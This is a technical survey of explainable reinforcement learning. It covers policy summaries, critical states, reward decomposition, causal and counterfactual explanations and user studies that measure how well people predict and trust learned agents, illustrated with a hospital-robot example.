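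People's confidence didn't reliably reflect how well they had judged the agents. In the first experiment, people compared the two stronger agents more accurately when they saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries than when they saw random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may think it is sufficient because they don't know what it left out. Choosing the better of two agents is also easier than predicting what either will do. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that early studies of this kind mainly measured how proficient people thought an agent was.

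### Critical states and the decision to take over

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use a similar measure to help people decide whether to deploy an agent and when to take control. They call a state critical if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well:

*maxₐ Q(s, a) − averageₐ Q(s, a) > t*

With a threshold *t* of 3, the only critical state in the table is the rolling bed. Using the average instead of the worst action matters when an agent has many possible actions. Huang and colleagues divided a simulated car's steering into 200 actions. One absurd steering angle could make almost any moment look important if the measure used the worst action, but it would barely change the average.

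The user compares the agent's critical states with her own idea of what is critical. She may find that the agent takes the wrong action in one of them, that it treats a harmless situation as critical, or that a situation she considers critical is missing.

To see how people react to each kind of error, Huang and colleagues made up sets of critical states for the video game Pong and showed them to 72 people. A wrong action clearly lowered people's trust ratings, but a missing critical state did not, even though it meant that the agent would probably miss balls coming from one direction. People who saw a set with a missing state or a false alarm tended to take control more often, but the evidence for this was weak (*p* = 0.11). Almost half of those who saw a faultless set still took control in a critical situation that the agent could handle.

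A second study, with 60 people, used two trained driving agents. The better agent crashed about once every 700 steps. The worse one crashed about once every 640 and failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Each participant saw both agents in one of three ways: ten critical states, a minute of ordinary driving, or randomly chosen states. Only those who saw critical states said they would take control from the worse agent significantly more often than from the better one. Their trust ratings also favoured the better agent, but not significantly.

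Seeing critical states also made people less likely to take control from either agent. This is desirable when the agent is the better one, but less clearly so when it has gaps in its driving. As in the motorway study by Menkes and colleagues, participants judged still scenes and never had to take control of a moving car.

### Choosing examples as a teacher would

Instead of asking what matters to the agent, a summary can start from what the viewer will conclude. Researchers call this machine teaching. If *M* is a model of how the viewer learns and *π̂(T, M)* is the policy she would infer from a set of examples *T*, the task is to find

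*max ρ(π̂(T, M), π\*)* with *|T| = k*

where *π\** is the agent's real policy and *ρ* measures how similar the two are.

A common choice for *M* is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. In the Bayesian version, the viewer has a degree of belief in each possible reward *R* and updates it when she sees the agent take action *a* in state *s*:

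*P(R | s, a) ∝ P(a | s, R) · P(R)*

She assumes that the agent usually picks good actions but sometimes slips:

*P(a | s, R) = exp(α·Qᴿ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(α·Qᴿ(s, b))*

*Qᴿ* is the Q-value if *R* is the true reward, and a higher *α* means fewer slips.

Suppose the nurse is 80% sure that the robot cares only about time and gives a 20% chance to the truth, which is that it also avoids crowds. She sees it take the long corridor when there are a few people in the short one. If only time matters, the short corridor is worth 8 and the long one 6. With *α* = 1, the chance of the robot taking the long corridor is then 1/(1 + e²) = 0.119. If it avoids crowds, the people lower the value of the short corridor to 5, and the chance rises to 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. Her belief that it avoids crowds becomes

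*0.2 × 0.731 / (0.2 × 0.731 + 0.8 × 0.119) = 0.61*

Other examples would have changed her mind more or less than this:

| What the nurse sees | Chance if only time matters | Chance if it avoids crowds | Her belief that it avoids crowds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both corridors empty, robot takes the short one | 0.881 | 0.881 | 20% |
| A few people in the short corridor, robot takes the long one | 0.119 | 0.731 | 61% |
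| Short corridor packed (now worth 2), robot takes the long one | 0.119 | 0.982 | 67% |

The packed corridor is the best single example, and she would learn nothing about crowds from the empty ones. But if she also wondered whether the robot refuses to pass even one person, she would need to see it go through a thin crowd too.

*Enabling Robots to Communicate Their Objectives* (Sandy Huang, David Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced this way of choosing examples. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) cites it as evidence that summaries can help people anticipate an agent's actions. The 2017 method requires the true reward to be on a list of candidates, and longer lists take more computation.

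Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein (2025), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, remove the list and start from the user's current belief. They represent it by a sample of possible rewards *R₁, …, Rₙ* and score each step of a demonstration by

*P(a | s, R\*) / averageᵢ P(a | s, Rᵢ)*

where *R\** is the true reward. The score is high when the agent's action is likely under the true reward but would surprise this user. For the packed corridor it is 0.982/0.292, or about 3.4. By Bayes' rule, this is also the factor by which the nurse's belief in the truth grows, from 20% to 67%. For a colleague who is already 95% sure that the robot avoids crowds, the score would be only 1.05, so the clip would be wasted on him.

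The method then plans a sequence of steps with a high total score. Choudhury and colleagues demonstrated it on a small grid with three goals. Their simulated user learned exactly according to the formula, but real users may learn differently.

### When people learn differently from the model

Lage and colleagues compared this kind of learner, who tries to work out what the agent wants, with one who only imitates. The imitator looks for the most similar situation she has seen and expects the agent to take the same action.

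The researchers first tested simulated learners. In a grid world where the agent moved between coloured tiles, the learner that inferred the agent's rewards answered all nine test questions correctly when given examples suited to it, but only 22% when given examples suited to the learner that imitated the agent. The imitating learner's score fell from 78% to 11% when it received the other learner's examples. The researchers had picked these examples and questions to show the contrast, but the pattern held in most of their wider simulations.

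They then gave 147 people a simulation test, which involved studying a summary and predicting the agent's action in nine new situations. Half saw the grid world, and the rest saw an agent that chose drugs for simulated HIV patients, with the disease and drug names disguised.

| Task | Examples chosen for an imitator | Examples chosen for a reward-inferring learner | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug choice | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% |
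| Grid world | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% |

In the drug task, 78% of participants described imitating, and only one described inferring a reward. Examples chosen for an imitator worked significantly better than those chosen for someone inferring a reward. Their greater variety may have contributed, because they showed 12 separate situations while the others showed short runs of consecutive ones. In the grid world, people used both strategies, and the choice of examples made no difference. Although the instructions said that the agent responded only to tile colour, some participants thought it was heading for the centre of the screen, a mistake that neither of the simulated learners could have made.

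The low scores are at least as important as the differences between them. Even with the better summary, people mispredicted more than half of the drug agent's choices.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) found more support for the reward-inferring model. Of 25 participants who had to explain their predictions, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and rewards, and only two mostly copied earlier examples. The tasks were grid puzzles, such as a taxi deciding whether to drive round mud. In both studies, people who reasoned about rewards tended to predict the agent better. This doesn't show that teaching others to reason this way would help them, because people who are good at such puzzles may already be more likely to reason about rewards.

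Narayan's main question was whether people learn a policy better by correcting mistakes, as pupils sometimes do in mathematics. All 39 participants watched the same demonstrations, with practice questions in between. One group predicted the robot's route, and a second also explained its predictions. A third saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. The wrong routes were common mistakes from an earlier study. Everyone took a test straight afterwards, and 30 returned for another 24 to 36 hours later.

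The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The two groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the tests while the first group got worse, which Narayan interprets as a sign of better retention. But the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.59 for the number of correct routes). With only 8 to 12 people per group at the second test, the study could also have missed a real benefit.

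### Describing the pattern in words

Clips leave it to the viewer to find the pattern. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, had a language model look for it instead:

1. A program turns everything the agent observed and did in 50 runs into short captions, such as where the key and the door are, followed by "move forward".
2. The language model (GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model) receives the captions with a description of the task and writes ten candidate summaries.
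3. A program measures how close the candidates are in meaning and picks one at a middling distance from their average, because the closest ones tend to be too general and the furthest too specific.

The agents moved around small grids where they had to open doors or avoid hazards. One agent could see only the squares next to it. According to its text summary, it went forward until it met an obstacle, then turned, keeping to the right-hand wall.

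Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning wrote their own summaries after watching two-minute videos of the agents. The generated texts covered 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted 82% of the points in the texts, counting partial matches as half. The students had seen only a small part of each agent's behaviour, so their agreement is better evidence that the texts were plausible than that they were complete.

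Admoni and colleagues then compared the texts with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study of 192 people, 75.5% of whom thought the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. In a second task, participants received one kind of summary and picked the matching agent from three short videos. The text and video groups did not differ significantly in accuracy for any of the three agents, but the text group was significantly more confident for the short-sighted agent.

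Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons for the agent's actions, and one believed it had revealed "code that the agent is using". But the language model had no access to the agent's network or Q-values. It inferred the reasons from the agent's behaviour, as a viewer would, and readers may have mistaken these inferences for information about the agent's internal workings.

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of this work, applies the method to Crafter, a survival game in which the record of one run can be too long for the model to read at once. The system summarises the record in parts, then summarises the summaries. This makes long runs manageable, but either stage could omit a rare mistake.

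### Summaries for teams of agents

A supervisor of several robots also needs to know which robots work together and which tasks must wait for others. Separate summaries of each robot can hide this. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) combines the robots' records into one diagram of tasks.

Suppose robot 1 clears some rubble and then helps robot 2 carry out a victim, while robot 3 puts out a fire elsewhere. The algorithm creates a box for each task and labels it with the robots that did it. It then draws an arrow from each robot's earlier task to its next one and deletes arrows that other paths make redundant. Here the only arrow between tasks leads from the rubble to the victim. No arrow connects the fire to either of them, so the supervisor can see that the records don't show whether the fire was put out before or after the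 other tasks.

In a study, 20 people answered questions such as whether one task always had to come before another. On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 right with summaries based on these diagrams and 3.1 with separate charts for each robot, but they rated the diagram-based summaries higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. In the SySLLM study, by contrast, people preferred the text but were no better at identifying agents.

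Each diagram describes a single run. The participants saw the three most frequent plans from 100 runs, which works well if the team usually follows one of a few plans. In the largest rescue simulation, with nine robots and seven tasks, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so three diagrams would represent 3% of the runs.

### Dangers the agent doesn't recognise

HIGHLIGHTS and critical states both use the agent's own value estimates to identify important moments. Suppose the hospital robot can't detect glass and approaches a glass door at the top of a staircase. It rates its four actions at 8.0, 7.9, 7.9 and 7.8, but driving forward has a true value of −50 because it would send the robot through the door and down the stairs. The true gap is about 58, which would put this moment at the top of the list. The robot computes a gap of only 0.2, less than for the empty corridor, so the nurse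 never sees the clip.

The selection can still reveal some faults. The clips will show the robot doing the wrong thing in a situation it correctly rates as dangerous, or rating a harmless situation as dangerous. Two of the ten critical states of the worse driving agent were false alarms of this second kind. But the method can't be expected to show a danger that the agent rates as ordinary, which is where the nurse most needs a warning. The Pong study suggests that she is unlikely to notice the gap herself, since a missing critical state did not lower people's trust ratings.

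Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may not recognise states that people would consider important, and propose combining the judgements of several agents. Comparing agents raises a similar problem. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act alike in the states they both rate as important, so their summaries can look similar even if one agent is much better overall. It proposes summarising their disagreements instead. If a second robot stops at the glass door and the first drives on, this summary would include the right clip, but only if the second robot can detect glass.

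Choosing examples as a teacher would doesn't solve the problem either, because the Bayesian model doesn't allow for an agent that has the right goal but can't see what is in front of it. Even if the nurse saw the robot drive through the glass door, the model would leave her only two explanations, that the robot slipped or that its reward favours what it did. She might conclude that it doesn't mind stairs, when in fact it avoids every staircase it can detect.

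The text summaries don't use Q-values, so they avoid this blind spot, but they depend on which runs the program records. If the robot reaches the glass door in one run out of 200, there is a 78% chance that it won't reach the door in any of 50 recorded runs (0.995⁵⁰ = 0.78). Someone who suspects the fault would do better to search for such situations or set one up.

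## Explaining why a learned agent chose one action over another

Even a good summary leaves individual choices unexplained. If the hospital robot learned its job by trial and error, its Q-values show that it rated the long corridor above the short one, but not whether the difference came from time, crowds or the risk of a collision.

### Splitting the reward into named parts

Designers often build a reward by adding up several things, such as points for arriving on time and penalties for collisions, but the agent normally receives only the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the agent each part separately. It learns one Q-value per part and chooses the action with the highest sum:

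*Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)*

where *c* stands for each named part in turn. To explain why the agent preferred action *a₁* to action *a₂*, a program subtracts the Q-values part by part:

*Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)*

Suppose a rescue robot goes through a damaged stairwell (action 1) instead of around the building (action 2):

| Part of the reward | Stairwell | Around the building | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
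| Victims reached | 30 | 18 | +12 |
| Time | −4 | −9 | +5 |
| Fuel | −3 | −5 | +2 |
| Damage to the robot | −16 | −2 | −14 |
| Total | 7 | 2 | +5 |

A supervisor can read four rows easily, but some rewards have many more parts. The one for OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2 had over ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. If *d* is the sum of the disadvantages, it is the smallest set *M* for which

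*Σ_{c in M} Δ_c > d*

Here *d* is 14. The advantage on victims is 12, so it isn't enough alone, but adding time brings the sum to 17. Adding fuel instead would bring it to 14, which equals *d* but doesn't exceed it. The program finds the set by adding advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds *d*.

It then looks for the disadvantages that make every advantage in the set necessary. Without time, the smaller of the two advantages, the sum falls to 12, and damage alone exceeds that. The full explanation is therefore that victims and time together outweigh damage. If the stairwell were better on every part, both sets would be empty, because there would be no trade-off to explain.

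### The designer's choice of parts

The explanation for a decision can change with how the designer divides the reward. Suppose the designer had combined victims and damage into one part called "mission outcome". The stairwell would then be 2 points worse on mission outcome, 5 better on time and 2 better on fuel. The time advantage alone would outweigh the worse mission outcome, so the supervisor would learn that the robot chose the stairwell to save time. Both explanations follow from the robot's Q-values, but the second leaves out that the robot accepted serious damage to reach more victims.

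*TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model, guided by a short description of the system, to rewrite the code of an existing reward function so that it returns several named parts. This saves work, but someone still has to check that the parts mean something to the user. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) suggests asking users which parts they would find meaningful and building the reward around those.

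### When the estimates are wrong

A Q-value predicts future reward, so it depends on what the agent will do next. An earlier method, HRA, updates each part of the Q-value as if the agent will pursue only that part's reward from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a small grid world with gold and treasure. The HRA agent stood directly below a treasure chest but kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the game. For any other move, one part predicted a reward for collecting gold, and another predicted a reward for taking the treasure later. The agent added the two predictions, although its actual policy would collect neither reward.

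Their own method first finds the action with the highest total, then updates every part on the assumption that the agent will take that action next. They prove that the parts converge to the correct values when the problem is small enough to store every value in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, which larger problems need.

Showing the HRA agent's Q-values would explain its choice faithfully, because the agent chose by adding them up. But they would mislead anyone who took them as a forecast of what the agent would achieve.

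An expert can use such errors to find faults that a single total would hide. In a simulated moon landing, the researchers found that even their well-trained agents based decisions near the landing pad almost entirely on shaping rewards, which are extra points that guide learning. The crash penalty had hardly any influence. They also found that the HRA agent predicted large positive values for parts of the reward that could only be penalties, and traced this to the software that adjusted the network during training.

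### What people learned from reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward decomposition with 124 people who had never taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four map areas at each of 14 decision points. One group saw only the game. The other three also saw bars showing the Q-value of each part of the reward, heat maps of what had influenced the agent's estimates, or both.

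At each decision point, participants predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and the explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions. Only the group with both bars and heat maps gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars did better than those who hadn't (*p* = 0.012), while the evidence that heat maps helped was weaker (*p* = 0.086).

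The bars also exposed a fault by showing large expected penalties for harming friendly units, even when the agent was about to attack an enemy. The trained agent never seemed to attack friendly units if it had another option. But during training it had sometimes hit them when acting at random, and its learning method had included the effects of those random moves in its estimates. Eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all of them had seen the bars, though most people who saw the bars missed it.

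Better descriptions didn't lead to consistently better predictions. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and the results varied widely with the situation:

- At four decision points, at least 75% of people without explanations predicted correctly, so there was little left to explain.
- At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. No group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.
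- At three more, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. At one of these, a simple rule such as "it attacks the enemy with the lowest health" gave the right answer, while some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen.

Using both explanations together also took more effort. At every decision point, the combination added more time than the bars alone and the heat maps alone added in total. The group given both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

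Septon and colleagues found clearer benefits when they asked people about an agent's priorities. Their two studies, with 127 and 159 participants, used simulated motorway driving and Pac-Man. Participants had to judge, for example, whether a car gave more weight to speed or to staying in the right-hand lane. Reward bars improved their answers in both studies but didn't make participants more satisfied or confident than video summaries did.

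The bars suited this task unusually well because they showed almost exactly what participants had to report. The agents also learned with HRA, and although the researchers checked that splitting the reward didn't harm the car's driving, that doesn't establish that its separate Q-values were accurate.

### Following the causes from action to reward

Reward bars show what the agent expects to gain, but not how its action would lead to that gain. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) adds these steps with a causal graph. Its example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a game in which players construct buildings, raise an army and attack each other.

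The designer draws the graph by hand. Its nodes are quantities such as the number of workers, supply depots, barracks and army units, and its arrows show which quantities affect which. The designer can also label an arrow with the action that produces the effect. During training, a program uses records of the agent's play to learn an equation for each effect, such as how the number of depots changes when the agent builds one.

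To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward. More depots allow more army units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings. If the chain is long, the program keeps only the first and last links, which give the immediate effect and the final goal.

The answer to "Why not build barracks?" takes three steps:

1. The program traces the chain from the action the agent took.
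2. It traces the chain from the alternative and uses the equations to estimate the conditions under which the agent would have chosen it.
3. It removes whatever the two have in common and reports the difference.

In the example, the agent has one supply depot, and the model estimates that the agent would build barracks if it had three. The program explains that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. This explanation leaves out the numbers, although "I have one depot and need three before I build barracks" would make the next move easier to predict.

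### Prediction, satisfaction and trust

Madumal and colleagues tested these explanations with 120 people, divided equally among four groups. After watching clips of the StarCraft agent and asking questions about it, participants predicted its next action in eight new clips. They scored 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
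|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Which variables the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal chain with extra detail about individual actions | 10.20 |
| Causal chain | 10.90 |

Participants who saw the simpler causal chain scored significantly higher than those who saw no explanation (*p* = 0.006) or the list of variables (*p* = 0.034), but those who saw the detailed version did not. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so the group without explanations had learned very little that helped them predict the agent. Even the best group was far from perfect, and participants did slightly worse when they had to combine chains from different clips to predict a new behaviour.

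People rated the causal chains higher than the lists of variables for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail, but only the rating for sufficient detail was significantly higher than with no explanation. Participants didn't feel they understood significantly more, even though their predictions were better.

Trust did not differ significantly between the groups on any of four measures. The researchers suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy StarCraft player. If it isn't trustworthy, an explanation that left trust unchanged would be working properly.

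### Where the causal graph comes from

The StarCraft explanations depend on a graph that a designer has to supply, and if the designer leaves out an arrow, no explanation can mention that effect. The equations also describe how actions affect the game, and the agent's network may choose between actions in a different way. As a partial check, the researchers used the equations to predict agents' actions. The predictions were right up to 95% of the time for the StarCraft agent, but only about 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous movements the method couldn't handle well.

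*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) learns the graph from data instead. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) also learns the arrows, but experts still choose the quantities that the graph connects. It argues that attaching actions to arrows is uninformative in games with many units. For example, an arrow showing that attacking units damage the enemy's base adds nothing to what people can see by watching.

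Zhang and colleagues' graphs show strategic effects. For example, more barracks lead to more long-range units, which reduce the enemy's heavy units. In a small study with eight experienced players, participants made eight correct predictions out of eight with these graphs, and four out of eight when they could look back at earlier moments and see scores for the influence of each feature. One player initially mistook a loop between two unit types for a contradiction; it meant that producing more of one left less for the other. The researchers say their graphs approximate the agent's behaviour without recovering the network's internal reasoning.

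### Showing the world the agent expected

If the nurse wants the robot to take the short corridor, knowing what would have to change may be more useful than knowing why the robot didn't take it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) use a world model to generate a picture of that changed situation. A world model is a network that predicts how the environment will change when the agent acts. Some agents already learn one so that they can practise without acting in the real environment.

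The method works forwards and then backwards:

1. The user names the action she expected, *a◇*.
2. The forward model estimates what would have followed from it, *P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a◇)*.
3. A reverse model starts from that predicted result and estimates what the situation should have been beforehand, *P(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, a◇)*.

The reverse model learns from the same recordings as the forward model, played backwards. In the hospital, it might produce a picture of the short corridor without the cleaning trolley. The nurse could then move the trolley, even though she can't retrain the robot.

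Singh and colleagues tested the pictures with 70 people. Participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simulated world with strange recipes, some of which used lava. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed something in the environment, and participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a picture of what the agent had expected at each snapshot.

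| What the researchers changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an unnecessary object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked access to a necessary object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed a necessary object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

Guessing would have been right about 6% of the time. People with the pictures were also more satisfied, reported less mental effort, and took about as long as the others. The pictures seem to have helped without adding work, unlike the combination of bars and heat maps.

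The test made this easier than it would often be in practice. The researchers had trained each agent in one unchanging environment so that it would fail when something moved. The reverse model had learned what that environment normally looked like, so participants could spot the change by comparing its pictures with the snapshots. The researchers also chose the snapshots and made sure that one showed the moment when the agent went wrong. A robot that had worked in hundreds of different kitchens might expect many arrangements, and a single picture of one could make an incidental detail look important.

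The reverse model also doesn't check that the agent would choose the desired action in the generated situation. Developers could test this by giving the picture to the policy and seeing which action it chooses. The study didn't test whether people could use the pictures to change the agent's behaviour.

People who saw the pictures trusted the system more (*p* = 0.034), although they had just watched it fail four times. The added trust may be reasonable if they trusted it to reveal its problems, but not if they concluded it was good at making coffee. More broadly, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers had applied counterfactual explanations of learned agents only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

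### From one choice to the whole policy

The differences between a robot's Q-values explain its choice only in the situation someone asked about. If a nurse learns that the robot took the long corridor because avoiding a crowd outweighed a two-minute delay, she still doesn't know what it would do if it were carrying an urgent blood sample.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 100 people could work out an agent's overall goal from explanations of single moments in Ms. Pac-Man. One agent had learned to eat dots, another to eat energy pills and ghosts, a third to survive, and a fourth to lose a life as fast as possible. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

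People identified the agent's goal correctly 22.5% of the time from heat maps and 28.7% of the time from a description of its next action. A summary of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps raised this to 34.9%. Most of that gain came from the agent that was trying to lose a life, because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. People did best, at 53.0%, with a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training.

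The study didn't test reward bars, causal chains or world-model pictures, but it does suggest that people need to see several steps of behaviour to recognise a goal. Septon and colleagues tried to give people a broader view by showing reward bars for the moments that HIGHLIGHTS selected as important. Overall, this was no better than showing bars for randomly chosen moments. It may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together, as with a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People judged that car's priorities correctly 55% of the time with bars for the important moments and 44% with bars for random ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

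## Why a satisfying explanation may not inform

How much people like an explanation, or feel they understand from it, may not match how much they learn. In the StarCraft study, causal chains improved people's predictions but did not significantly increase their feeling that they understood the agent. Most readers of SySLLM's text summaries preferred them to videos, but these readers were no better at recognising the agent.

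Suppose the hospital robot's screen shows "I analysed current conditions and chose the best route for your delivery." The nurse may find this clear and reassuring, and give it a high score on a satisfaction questionnaire. But the robot could display the same sentence for any route, so it doesn't help her predict what the robot will do.

### Ways to test an explanation

| Test | What the user does | What it can show | What it can miss |
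|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Rates satisfaction, trust or understanding | Whether people like the explanation and may want to use it | Whether they learned anything true |
| Description | Says, writes or draws how the agent works | Which beliefs are right, wrong or absent | Knowledge that people can use but not put into words |
| Forward simulation | Predicts what the agent will do in a new situation | Whether the user's picture carries over to new cases | Whether she is right for the right reasons |
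| Counterfactual simulation | Sees what the agent did, then predicts what it would do if something changed | Whether she knows what the action depended on | How well she can predict unrelated situations |
| Choice between agents | Picks the better of two agents | Whether she can compare their quality | Whether she knows where either one fails |
| Task performance | Does a real task with the agent's help | Whether the explanation improves results | Whether better understanding caused the improvement |

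*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents a framework that relates the measures used to evaluate explainable AI. In it, initial instruction gives users a first mental model of the system, which experience and explanations then refine. A better mental model should lead to better performance and to appropriate trust and reliance. The paper distinguishes an explanation's goodness, which independent judges rate with a checklist, from satisfaction, the extent to which users *feel* they understand the system. The framework treats the link from satisfaction to a good mental model as a hypothesis, so researchers have to measure the two separately.

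Hoffman and colleagues also developed a satisfaction scale and tested it with eight volunteers, who rated good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant. The bad explanations were sparse and contained errors and irrelevant details, so the trial doesn't show whether a fluent but uninformative explanation would also score low.

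Researchers can find out what users believe about a system by having them think aloud, draw a diagram, explain the system in their own words or predict its behaviour. One way to score such answers is to break an expert's explanation into separate statements and count how many the user also gives. An expert's explanation of cruise control might contain six statements, so a user who gives three of them scores 50%. A user who gives the same three and adds three false ones would also score 50%, because the score measures only completeness.

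Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method of testing understanding, because different methods can give different results. In one study they cite, people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behavior better. In another, people learned to control a simulated factory process while misunderstanding how it worked. Predictions are quick to collect, but Hoffman and colleagues advise also asking users how confident they are and why they expect the result they predicted.

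### Measuring the gain in prediction

A user may predict an agent well without any explanation, so the useful figure is the improvement over a baseline. If *n* is the number of test cases and *f(xᵢ)* is what the agent does in case *i*, the gain is

*G = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[pᵢ = f(xᵢ)] − (1/n) Σᵢ 1[bᵢ = f(xᵢ)]*

Here *pᵢ* is the user's prediction with explanations, *bᵢ* is her prediction without them, and *1[…]* equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the nurse predicts 12 of the robot's 20 turns correctly before seeing explanations and 15 afterwards, the gain is 15 percentage points.

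The choice of test cases matters as much as the formula. If the robot takes the best route in 90% of the test cases, a nurse who knows the building but nothing about the robot can score 90% by always predicting the best route. If the robot goes wrong in half of the test cases, the same strategy scores 50%, and she has to know something about the robot's faults to do better.

### Learning to predict a system's failures

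Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of this kind in *It Takes Two to Tango*. Their system, Vicki, answered questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. It was right about 62% of the time and had some regular quirks. For example, it often answered "2" to "How many" questions, and gave the main colour of the picture when asked the colour of a small object.

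Participants predicted either whether Vicki would answer correctly or what its exact answer would be. Each person saw one question paired with 100 photographs. The first 50 were for training, during which some participants saw the result after each prediction. Nobody received feedback on the last 50.

| Task | Without feedback in training | With feedback in training |
|---|---|---|
| Predict success or failure | 62.7% correct | 75.8% correct |
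| Predict the exact answer | 21.3% correct | 51.1% correct |

Always predicting success would have scored 58.3%, and always giving Vicki's most frequent answer to the question would have scored 31.4%. People who received feedback scored higher than both, so they learned more from 50 examples than just what Vicki does most often.

Other participants received the same feedback plus either a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves) or one of two kinds of heat map. None of these three explanations significantly improved predictions, and some groups did slightly worse than participants who received only feedback. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

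Only 14 people tested each kind of explanation on each task, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Vicki's internal scores did contain useful information. A neural network trained on about 81,000 examples used the scores for all 1,000 answers to predict Vicki's failures with 81% accuracy. A simple cut-off on Vicki's confidence in its top answer was only 60% accurate, which suggests that the bar chart left out much of the information useful for predicting failures.

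Examples also helped less when the researchers grouped photographs by the answer Vicki had given. People who trained on these groups guessed the shared answer 68.7% of the time in training, but scored only 41.6% on single photographs afterwards, compared with 51.1% for people who had trained on single photographs.

### Five explanation methods compared

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) criticises studies, including a 2018 follow-up to the Vicki study, for explaining the same cases that people had to predict. An explanation shown beside a test case can give away the answer, so Hase and Bansal's own forward test used different cases from the ones explained. Their experiment also balanced correct and incorrect outputs and made participants predict every case.

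They tested two kinds of neural network. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal details to classify people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. The five explanation methods were:

- **LIME**, which lists the words or details that most influenced the output, with a weight for each.
- **Anchor**, which gives a rule under which the output will very probably stay the same.
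- **Prototype**, which shows the most similar known example and the features that make it similar.
- **Decision boundary**, which changes the input step by step until the output flips.
- **Composite**, which combines the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, giving 39 sessions and 2,166 predictions. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples and predicted the network's output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, its true label and the network's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of the input. They later repeated this with an explanation of the original output.

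The table gives the gains in percentage points. The columns for reviews and income combine both tests, and the last two columns combine both kinds of data.

| Method | Reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
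| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |
| *Accuracy before explanations* | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |

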